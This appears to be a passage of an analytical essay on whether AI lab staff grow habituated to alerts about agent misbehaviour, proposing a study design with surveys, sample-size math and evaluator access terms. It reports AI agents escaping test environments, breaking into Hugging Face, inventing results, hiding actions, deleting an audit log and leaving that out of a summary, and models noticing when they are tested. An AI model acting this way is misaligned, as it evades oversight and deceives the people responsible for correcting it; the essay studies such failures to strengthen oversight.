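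A heavy workload could explain a hasty decision that day. Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often ran many evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, so fewer people may have been available to handle each alert. But nobody has published how many alerts the responders had that day or how long they spent on this one.

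**Unclear responsibility** fits the gap between June 27 and July 5 particularly well, because one group had identified the message board but the leaders of the response didn't know about it. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must join a response and who may stop a test, which suggests this was unclear before. But habituation could have caused the breakdown in communication, because people pass on what they think is important, and the group may not have mentioned the message board because such things no longer struck them as remarkable.

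Hindsight affects all of these explanations. Suppose that OpenAI's tests had set off 200 alerts like the one on June 27, that staff let every test continue, and that two of the alerts preceded real harm. Staff would have been right 198 times, but an investigator who worked backwards from the harm would find only the other two alerts and might conclude that staff ignored every warning. To measure the responders' discrimination and threshold, we would also need to know how they handled the harmless alerts, and OpenAI has not published comparable data on those.

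But hindsight isn't a complete defense. If one alert in 100 leads to real harm, the odds are 99 to 1 against it. If missing a break-in is 1,000 times as bad as pausing a test for nothing, the rule from signal detection theory is to stop whenever

$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{99}{1{,}000} \approx 0.1$$

Staff should then let a test continue only if what they see is at least ten times as likely with a harmless alert as with a dangerous one. An improvised message board probably doesn't meet that standard, so the advice on June 27 may have been a mistake even given what staff knew. Habituation can make the threshold for stopping a test too high, but so can a release schedule or a misunderstanding about who is in charge.

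OpenAI's new procedure lowers the threshold for pausing, whatever the cause. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That seems sensible, but a decision to pause will now be weaker evidence of how worried staff were.

The outside investigators can't serve as the newcomers. Although they were new to OpenAI, they had studied AI misbehavior for years, and they knew how the incident had ended. OpenAI hasn't said how long its on-call staff had worked there or how many similar alerts they had handled, so we don't know whether they were veterans. A fair comparison would need people of known experience to judge the alert as it looked on June 27.

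### Records that could settle it

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's report contains almost none of its employees' reasoning. That reasoning, along with some ordinary records, would be the most useful evidence.

| Record | What would suggest habituation | What would suggest something else |
|---|---|---|
| Responders' notes from June 27 | "We see these all the time," with no check on where the agents could go | A specific reason to think that the agents were contained, or a doubt about who could stop the test |
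| Each responder's earlier alerts | Fewer decisions to stop as similar alerts accumulate, with a recovery after time away | The same decisions from new and long-serving responders |
| How the earlier alerts ended | Staff dismissed dangerous alerts as readily as harmless ones | Staff had checked nearly all of them and found them harmless |
| The queue that day and the time spent | A careful reading with little else to do | Many open alerts and a few minutes for each |
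| Messages from the team that saw the escapes in May | Nobody thought the sighting worth passing on | The team raised it and managers put the schedule first |

No single row would be enough. The responders' notes, for example, would have to be read alongside the record of how earlier alerts ended.

Some of this material may become public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. Notes from before July 20 would be the most useful, because the people who wrote them didn't yet know about the break-in.

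## Whether people who know AI safety well are less alarmed

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew AI safety best were more alarmed than the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if long acquaintance with the dangers of AI made people calmer. He asked how well they knew several concepts, including scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than people). Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly," compared with 41% of the others.

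### Who answered Field's survey

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Most of the people he approached had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He also wrote to around 100 PhD students and about 20 contacts on LinkedIn. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his work. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and 9% worked on AI safety. Field warns that experts already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

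The 15% is only about four of the 26 people (23% of respondents) who knew scalable oversight. The safety researchers' average ratings are consistent with a group of seven. Their average for the off-switch statement was 1.29 on a five-point scale, which in a group of seven means that none of them agreed with it. If all seven knew the term, as seems likely, removing them leaves about four of 19 people, or 21%. That is still only half of 41%, but with 19 people the difference could be chance.

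Much of the result may therefore come from a few people who study AI safety for a living, and they may well have been worried before they learned the vocabulary. Someone who thinks we can always turn an AI off has little reason to take a job working out how to supervise it. Field leans towards the opposite explanation, suggesting that some experts are skeptical because they don't know the research.

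He also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. The warnings had no statistically significant effect on people's views. If learning the arguments readily made experts worried, we would expect some change. But the texts took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got past that part of the survey, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

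Knowing a concept is different from having seen many incidents. An engineer who has handled 500 alerts may never have heard of scalable oversight, which a student can learn about in an afternoon without opening an incident file. Field's most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning methods than the others. If familiarity with those methods reflects time spent working with models, this result is weak evidence of the habituation signature. Field's own explanation is that these respondents worry about future systems rather than the failures of existing ones.

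### AI experts and the public

AI experts as a whole are less worried than the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) describes a study of US voters and AI experts in which both groups favored regulation, but the voters considered large-scale risks to society more likely and more damaging. In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 members of the US public and more than 1,000 US-based authors of AI publications. The experts were significantly more optimistic about AI's effects on medical care, the economy and education, according to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026).

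These gaps are consistent with habituation, but the experts counted as experts because they had published on AI, which doesn't require having seen it misbehave. They also know more about the technology than the public does, and their careers depend on it. People who expect AI to do harm are probably less likely to go into AI research, just as people who expect no harm are less likely to go into AI safety. These differences in who enters each field could explain why AI experts are calmer than the public and why safety researchers are more worried than other AI experts.

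People can also be optimistic about AI in medicine or schools and still fear a catastrophe. Field cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers in which roughly 40% put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

Experts and the public may worry about similar things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (27%), followed by the concentration of power (24%) and disinformation (22%). *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* summarizes a 2023 survey of 122 members of the German public, in which cybersecurity was also the most critical concern and people considered threats to their careers unlikely. The surveys asked different questions, so they don't show which group was more worried about cyberattacks.

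The experts' answers also depended on what the researchers asked. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 risks when experts chose their concerns but 20th when they rated severity. One reason may be that they rated severity only for risks they specialized in, but could choose their concerns from the whole list. Staff at a laboratory might likewise rank the same incidents differently if asked how worried they were rather than how serious the incidents were.

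### Two insiders who left alarmed

Few of the people in these surveys have spent years reading about AI misbehavior as part of their jobs. David Robinson had by the time he resigned from OpenAI around the start of October 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Robinson writes that after three and a half years he was among the company's longest-serving employees. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

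Robinson argues that AI companies need safety expertise from other fields. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He points out that in airports and nuclear plants, layers of backup stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. According to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, he blames OpenAI's approach on "unimpeded optimism" among people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. Such people may have been relaxed from their first day, before any incidents could have dulled their reactions.

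Robinson's own concern seems to have grown as the systems changed. In WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he says that releasing models and learning from the results worked well for chatbots, but that agents acting in the world need far more rigor. Similarly, the Challenger engineers objected once the temperature fell outside the range they had experience with. Robinson worries most about a system that pursues its own aims and resists being shut down, though he thinks this is still some way off.

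Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ..." according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models' ability to detect when someone is testing them had once been science fiction and was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs." Daily contact had made this ordinary to him, but he was still alarmed about where AI was heading.

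Like Cotra, both men were alarmed despite long exposure, but two cases show little about how long exposure usually affects judgment. Coxon trained models rather than reviewing incidents. He had also been at Anthropic for only four months, so a study that measured exposure by time with the current employer would have counted him as a newcomer. Nobody recorded how either man would have rated an incident file when he started.

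### People who say their alarm has faded

By contrast, a blogger who follows AI wrote in 2026 that the Hugging Face attack was the clearest real-world case yet of a danger that safety researchers had long discussed, but somehow didn't feel like a big deal. The blogger already knew that AI systems cheat on tests and can hack computers, so was surprised mainly by the attack's scale. The blogger also thought that people adjust very easily, and that incidents that would have sounded frightening a couple of years earlier now hardly attract attention.

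The first reason is knowledge and the second is much closer to habituation. The blogger gives both but can't tell how much each contributed. Feeling little alarm also needn't mean giving a low severity rating, since someone who calls an attack important but can't feel alarmed about it might still give it a 5.

More of these accounts wouldn't help much, because people whose reactions have faded may not notice, and those whose reactions haven't changed have little reason to write about them. Anyone who compares today's reaction with an earlier one is also relying on memory or imagining how they would have felt. And this blogger was writing as an observer, not as someone who reviews incidents for a laboratory.

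### How departures alone create a gap

Later surveys of OpenAI's staff will miss Robinson, and a steady stream of such departures can look like habituation. Suppose a laboratory hires 100 people a year. Half would rate the deleted log a 4 and half a 2, and none of them ever changes their mind. Each year, 30% of the worried employees leave, but only 10% of the relaxed ones do. After *t* years, the average rating among those who remain from one year's hires is

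$$2 + 2 \times \frac{0.7^t}{0.7^t + 0.9^t}$$

| Years since hiring | Remaining staff who give a 4 | Remaining staff who give a 2 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 35 | 45 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 17 | 36 | 2.64 |
| 5 | 8 | 30 | 2.44 |

The average falls a little with every year of service, as it would if each file slightly dulled everyone's reaction. But it could also fall because the more alarmed staff left, so a steady decline with exposure would be weak evidence for habituation unless researchers also knew who had left.

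Departures can even hide growing alarm. Suppose ten of the 50 relaxed employees become worried after seeing several incidents and now give a 4. The average for all 100 rises from 3.0 to 3.2. If 45 of the 60 worried employees then leave, the 55 who remain average about 2.5. Someone comparing them with new hires would conclude that exposure makes people less worried, even though it made ten employees more worried and none less worried.

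The size of this effect at real laboratories depends on how many worried people leave. A few well-known resignations would hardly change the average at a company of several thousand, but they could change it considerably in a safety team of 20. Dismissals count too, whatever the reason. Mint reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for violating its policies on sensitive information.

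Some alarmed veterans stay in their jobs. IBTimes Australia reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads scalable oversight there, also supported Coxon, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*. If worry about AI keeps some people in safety jobs while less worried colleagues leave, departures would raise the veterans' average instead of lowering it. Hubinger also said that current models do not threaten extinction, so he might still give the deleted log a low rating.

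Coxon later said he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. If he returned, a study that counted only time with the current employer would again class him as a newcomer, and his rating would widen the gap between newcomers and veterans.

### Shares and careers

The people who stay may also have money at stake. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have become his to keep, and told Mills that he had nothing more to gain from raising the company's value. But he kept his shares in OpenAI. NDTV reports that when a Stanford professor asked why, he answered, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money." He had already accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, so owning shares had not stopped him from being alarmed or saying so.

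Long-serving staff don't always have more money at stake than newcomers. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their stock vests, so a new hire who leaves in her fourth month loses all of it, while a veteran keeps whatever has vested. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares first. If worried employees wait for a vesting date and then leave, the average severity rating among remaining staff should drop just afterwards, and habituation would not explain that timing.

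A stake in the company's success could lower an employee's rating in two ways. Suppose she owns $2 million in shares, and rating an incident as serious would delay a release and reduce their value by 5%, costing her $100,000. She might privately consider the incident a 4 but report a 2 to avoid that loss. Or years of wanting the company to succeed might have changed her judgment, so that she believes it is a 2. An anonymous study, where a high rating costs her nothing, should remove the first effect but not the second.

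Coxon wrote that the first kind of softening is common, with executives and senior researchers choosing sensible-sounding words for the press but expressing fear in private. This is one person's account of other people's conversations. Not all OpenAI staff defend the company in public. Mowshowitz quotes Joshua Achiam, who works there, calling the core of Robinson's criticism correct, and a colleague who posts as "roon" calling the company's approach of releasing models and learning from experience a massive success.

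Personal stakes can also push ratings up. Safety researchers get jobs and funding partly because other people take the danger seriously. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, some of Coxon's critics claimed that his exit was part of a coordinated plan to win regulation that favors the largest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and only then asked members of the AI safety community for advice. Even if the critics are wrong about him, outside judges recruited from AI safety groups would have careers that depend on AI risk. A gap between their ratings and those of a laboratory's veterans could therefore come from both groups' personal stakes.

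## How to run the comparison on AI incidents

The choice of outside judges, files and questions could decide the result before anyone starts rating. Nobody seems to have published a protocol for running the comparison on AI incidents, so the plan below is a proposal, including its file counts, questions and sample sizes. Published work supports only the steps with a named source.

The plan needs three groups of judges. The veterans have handled incidents at the laboratory for years. The new hires rate the files in their first week, before they can absorb local standards. The outsiders are technically skilled people who work outside AI, such as security engineers at a bank, and their ratings would help show whether standards have drifted across the whole laboratory. Researchers should measure exposure by counting the files each person has opened, because people remember past failures poorly.

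### The incident files

About 36 short files would be enough to start with. At three or four minutes each, they take about two hours to rate.

Much of the material for the comparison is already public. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped their test environments, and others invented results or tried to hide what they had done. System cards, the documents that companies publish alongside new models, describe more cases.

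Companies also disclose incidents separately. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that staff saw while using a long-running model internally. The company's existing tests had missed these failures, and it suspended access to the model. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behavior about two months after the Hugging Face attack became public, and announced a system for reporting such cases.

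There may be many more incidents that outsiders can't see. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested that claim.

Published incidents are a skewed sample, because people publish only the ones they find remarkable. Harmless episodes that looked bad at first rarely appear, yet researchers need them to measure false alarms. The laboratory would have to take these harmless episodes from its own closed cases, using only those that somebody had investigated to the end.

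| Type of file | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, with a cause that investigators later established | 12 | Measures the hit rate |
| Harmless, but alarming at first sight | 12 | Measures the false-alarm rate |
| A kind of misbehavior that the veterans haven't handled | 6 | Shows whether veterans react more strongly to something unfamiliar |
| Anchoring vignettes, half of them mild and half grave | 6 | Shows how each group uses the scale |

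Establishing the causes takes the most work. Under METR's proposal for incident investigations, as The Decoder describes it, independent researchers would run the models involved, try to reproduce the behavior and search the training data for similar episodes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a laboratory should start with cases that somebody has already investigated. The investigators shouldn't also serve as judges.

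An editor then removes names, dates and the outcome. In the invented file about the deleted audit log, the editor would cut the sentence about restoring the log from a copy, because a harmless ending can make readers feel safer.

Eryk Salvaggio, a Cambridge researcher cited in The Indian Express, argues that words such as "deceptive" and "rogue" can carry assumptions about an AI system's intentions. The file should therefore state that the agent's summary left out the deletion, and let the judges decide whether that amounts to concealment.

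Researchers could also write two versions of some files, differing in one fact. In one version, the engineer forbids the agent to delete the log. In the other, she allows it to delete anything older than a month, which includes the log. Half the newcomers and half the veterans would read each version. If newcomers rate the forbidden deletion as much more serious than the permitted one, and veterans give both a 2, the veterans have stopped responding to a fact that should matter. Researchers could see this without knowing how serious either version was.

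### Three questions about each file

A single severity rating mixes the damage an incident did with what it implies about the system. Under the plan, participants answer separate questions about each, then say what the laboratory should do. The table shows how two people might answer for the deleted log.

| Question | A score of 1 | A score of 5 | Newcomer | Veteran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much harm did the incident do? | None | Lasting damage outside the company | 1 | 1 |
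| What does the behavior reveal about the system? | An ordinary software fault | A tendency that would be dangerous with wider access | 4 | 2 |
| What action is due? | Record the incident | Stop using the model until someone understands what happened | 4 | 3 |

These two raters agree about the harm, disagree about what the deletion reveals, and are closer on what to do about it. A single rating from each would not have shown where they disagreed.

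Recent arguments over AI incidents support rating what an incident reveals separately from the action it calls for. The Indian Express describes an essay by Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who have long doubted that AI will escape human control. They concede that companies have implemented basic controls less well than the two of them expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting weak environments. But they don't think the incidents show that people are losing control of AI. Someone who shares their view might give an agent's escape a 2 for what it reveals and a 4 for the action it calls for, because the company urgently needs better containment.

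No outcome can show whether answers to the second question are right, so judges should also predict something engineers can check, such as how often the agent would delete the log in 100 reruns.

METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report that relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the company's models. It concluded that the cited results were little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the framing, the coarse questions, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. A severity study could easily have all four problems, but the checkable predictions would at least show how well calibrated its judges were.

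### Three designs

The weakest design is a one-time comparison, in which veterans and newcomers rate the same files once. A laboratory could finish it within weeks. It would show whether the two groups' ratings differ and whether veterans are better at telling serious files from harmless ones. But the groups joined at different times, and different kinds of people have left each, so the design can't show that anyone's judgment changed.

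A follow-up study compares each new hire's ratings over time. New hires rate 12 files in their first week, another 12 after six months and the last 12 after a year. The researchers vary which set comes first, and can use the Rasch model to adjust for sets that contain more serious incidents.

Someone outside the company keeps in touch with staff who leave and asks them to rate their remaining files. If the leavers averaged 3.6 in their first week and those who stayed averaged 2.9, departures explain at least part of any gap between new hires and veterans. The leavers' later ratings are also useful because they no longer have a job there to protect.

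News affects everyone's ratings, though. People who joined a laboratory in May 2026 would have given their six-month ratings in November, after the Hugging Face attack and around the time of California's lawsuit. Their ratings might have risen even if daily exposure was dulling their reactions. The researchers should have the outside group rate files on the same dates and compare how much each group's ratings change.

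The strongest design assigns exposure at random. All the recruits are new to AI incidents, and over two weeks each reads 100 documents from one of three piles.

| Group | What it reads |
|---|---|
| Many incidents | 100 incident files, including how each one ended |
| Few incidents, with statistics | 5 incident files, 95 reports of ordinary software bugs, and a one-page table of how the 100 incidents ended |
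| Few incidents | 5 incident files and 95 reports of ordinary software bugs |

Everyone then rates the same new files. If the second and third groups' ratings differ, the difference comes from knowing the statistics. The first and second groups both know how the 100 incidents ended, so a difference between their ratings comes from having read the files one by one.

Habituation isn't the only possible cause of that difference. The first group will have learned details that the table leaves out, and people who learn about outcomes one at a time tend to underweight rare ones. To help separate these explanations, all three groups should rate more files after a month without reading any. If the first group's ratings have recovered by then, habituation becomes the better explanation.

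The experiment could show that two weeks of repetition can lower ratings, but the follow-up design would still be needed to show whether the ratings given by a laboratory's own staff fall.

### How many people the study needs

The required numbers depend on the size of the gap. Suppose that veterans' average ratings are 0.3 standard deviations below newcomers', where the standard deviation measures how much people within a group differ from each other. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of a false positive. The usual approximation for two separate groups is

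$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.3^2} \approx 175 \text{ per group}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If the same people give ratings twice, their stable differences in leniency cancel out. With a correlation *r* of 0.7 between a person's first and second ratings, the study needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1 - r)\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.3^2} \approx 53 \text{ people}$$

If researchers could reach only three-quarters of the participants for the second rating, they would have to start with 71. A randomized experiment in which everyone also rates some files beforehand would need about 89 people per group, because 1 − *r*² replaces 1 − *r* in the calculation.

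A correlation of 0.7 is realistic only if people rate several files each time. Suppose that judges' leniency has a standard deviation of half a point, and that any single rating also strays from the judge's usual standard by about one point. Two ratings of single files would then correlate at only 0.2:

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 1^2} = 0.2 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 1^2/12} = 0.75$$

Averages over 12 files correlate at 0.75. That figure still assumes that a judge's leniency stays the same for a year, but the long study of examination raters found that it often changes. If the correlation were 0.5, the follow-up would need 88 people instead of 53.

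In this example, 0.3 standard deviations is about 0.17 points on the five-point scale, a very small gap. Users who had experienced an agent's failure and users who had only imagined it differed by 0.60 points. A laboratory that cared only about gaps that large could detect one with fewer than 20 people per group.

The study needs enough files as well as enough people. Suppose the gap between veterans' and newcomers' ratings varies across incidents with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The average gap over 36 files then has a standard error of 0.6/√36, or 0.1 points, however many people take part. If the average gap were 0.17 points, it would be less than two standard errors. The researchers could conclude that veterans rated these 36 files more mildly, but they would need more files to conclude the same about incidents in general.

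Most laboratories would struggle to find 175 veterans. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a documentary's estimate that fewer than 200 people work specifically on AI safety, compared with more than 20,000 working on artificial general intelligence. That count may be rough, and engineers outside safety teams see incidents too. A comparison of 20 veterans with 20 newcomers could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 0.9 standard deviations. A study that followed 20 people over time could detect a change of about 0.5 standard deviations.

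Several companies could pool their staff to reach the required sample size. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI tools at work, one short of the 350 needed for two groups of 175. Pooling would introduce differences between companies, so each should contribute both veterans and newcomers.

### What each explanation predicts

Once the researchers find a gap between how long-exposed staff and newcomers judge incidents, they can change one condition at a time and see whether the gap shrinks. The predictions below assume that the gap has only one cause.

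| Change | Habituation | Knowledge | Selection | Personal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers receive the veterans' background knowledge | Gap stays | Gap shrinks or closes | Gap stays | Gap stays |
| Veterans return from a long leave | Gap shrinks, then grows again | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap stays |
| The misbehavior is of a new kind | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks, unless general knowledge of agents still helps | Gap stays | Gap stays |
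| Answers are anonymous | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap shrinks if veterans were softening their answers |

If selection explains the difference between long-exposed staff and newcomers, none of these steps should change the ratings, because none of them alters who joined or who left. Evidence for selection has to come from the first-week ratings of people who later resigned.

Asking staff to rate a new kind of misbehavior helps distinguish habituation and knowledge from selection and personal stakes, but it doesn't separate habituation from knowledge. Veterans have neither grown used to such incidents nor learned how they usually end, while a relaxed temperament or owning company shares should still affect their ratings.

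The background knowledge would fit on two pages, with definitions of technical terms and a count of how often each type of incident had led to damage. If veterans wrote it freely, they might also pass on their attitude through remarks like "these are almost always nothing." If the gap closes after newcomers read the summary, knowledge is a good explanation for it. Knowledge could still be responsible if the gap remains, because even a neutral summary can't teach a newcomer to recognize a clean-up command at a glance.

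Anonymity has a similar limit: if the gap remains, personal stakes could still have changed what the veterans believe.

Few people take a long leave in any one year, so a laboratory could instead move some randomly chosen reviewers to other work for two months. It should compare these reviewers' ratings before and after the break with those of colleagues who stayed.

Detecting that the gap has narrowed takes many more people than detecting the gap itself. Suppose the two-page summary halves a gap of 0.3 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 700 newcomers with the summary and 700 without it to detect the drop, or about 210 who rated files both before and after reading it. Anonymity could change both veterans' and newcomers' ratings, so researchers would need to test both groups with and without it. They would need about 1,400 people in each of the four resulting groups to show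 that anonymity halves the gap. That is unrealistic, so a real study could detect only large effects of anonymity.

### Recognized incidents, confidentiality and guessing

Many judges will recognize the Hugging Face attack however thoroughly an editor disguises it, and they will then know how it ended. Veterans will probably recognize more files than newcomers. After each file, the researchers should ask the judge whether she thinks she has read about the incident before. If many people in either group say yes, the researchers should drop the file for everyone, because dropping it only for those who recognized it would leave the two groups rating different sets of files.

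Staff may also worry about what happens to their answers. Two of the three researchers OpenAI recently dismissed believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak." OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, an employee who has followed the dispute might hesitate to tell an outside researcher that an incident deserved a 5.

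The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. In such a lawsuit, lawyers on either side might want a record of which employees considered which incidents serious, so a company's own lawyers might advise against creating one.

Participants could instead choose a private code and enter it each time, so that researchers could link a person's ratings over a year without storing anyone's name. But in a team of ten, a job title and a start date are enough to identify someone, so the study should record exposure in broad bands and publish no averages for very small groups.

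Veterans who guess the study's purpose may try to prove that they haven't grown complacent, and rate incidents as more serious than they would at work. The researchers can truthfully describe the study as one about how people judge incident reports. After the ratings, they should ask everyone what they thought the study was for, and then explain the hypothesis. If veterans who guessed correctly gave higher ratings than those who didn't, the true gap between veterans and newcomers may be larger than the measured one.

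Another option is to tell staff that some alerts will be tests, then add old alerts to their daily queue. Their decisions would be close to their usual ones. But each test alert takes time from real ones, which is a serious problem for a team that already struggles to keep up.

### Who could run it

A laboratory has the files and staff needed for the comparison, but it also has an interest in the result. A finding that its reviewers had become numb to incidents would embarrass it and might draw a prosecutor's attention. Outside researchers would be freer to publish such a finding, but they might not get access to the files and staff.

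Running the comparison has become somewhat easier since September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic has gone further so far. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

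Two of the terms would matter for a study of staff. First, Anthropic's employees can share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Second, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

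METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture is also an evaluator, but Tom's Guide notes that it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. That would make it a poor choice for a study that has to rule out personal stakes.

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. On November 16, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

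| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Announced limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

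Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the AI safety researcher who had called the agents' earlier activity a warning sign, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

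Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. If this rule also covered questionnaires, OpenAI could block publication of a severity study's results, because nobody outside the company could independently establish how its staff had rated the files.

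As of late November 2026, neither company had announced that any evaluator would study how its staff judge incidents. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four projects at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, and this study would fit best in a project that did. Apollo's four months are too short for a one-year follow-up but long enough for a one-time comparison. Outside researchers have already made shorter visits. According to METR, two people from METR and Redwood Research recently spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents.

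METR's team at Anthropic is probably best placed to run the full plan. Its members are too experienced to act as the newcomers, but working inside a company may change their judgment too, so they could rate one set of files now and another in a year. With six people rating, only a very large change would be detectable.

### A fixed AI model as a rater

Unlike people, a saved copy of an AI model does not change over a year, so it can rate this year's incidents by the same standard as last year's if researchers keep its instructions and settings the same. It should rate each file several times, because its answers vary somewhat from run to run, and each time in a fresh session, so that earlier files can't influence it.

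A model's ratings of the same incidents would help when each year's staff rate only that year's incidents. Suppose the staff's average falls from 3.4 to 2.8 while the model's falls from 3.3 to 3.1. The model's ratings suggest that the incidents became milder by about 0.2 points. The other 0.4 points of the staff's decline would come from changes in the staff, through habituation, learning or turnover.

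A brief search found no study that had tried a model in this role. The nearest evidence comes from the outside review of the Hugging Face attack, and it is discouraging. The investigators had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they called "significantly worse" than human researchers', according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' analyses often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but these criticisms are the investigators' own.)

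An inaccurate rater can still be useful for detecting change if its errors stay the same, but they may not. A model saved in 2026 might rate familiar incidents sensibly but give inaccurate ratings to a kind of misbehavior that first appears in 2028. Its ratings would then become less accurate because the incidents had changed, and researchers could mistake this for a change in the staff. The same could happen if reports become longer or more technical over the years and this affects the model's ratings.

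The model may also have learned its standard from people who were already habituated. If a company trained it on its own staff's past severity ratings, the model's ratings would reproduce the veterans' leniency at that time. The company could then use the model to check whether staff had become more lenient since, but not whether they were too lenient to begin with.

Using several models from different companies would be safer than using one, especially since a model might underrate incidents involving models closely related to it. The researchers should also have people outside the laboratory re-rate a sample of old and new files each year. If the outsiders' and models' ratings of seriousness stay the same and only the staff's ratings fall, the staff's judgment has probably changed.
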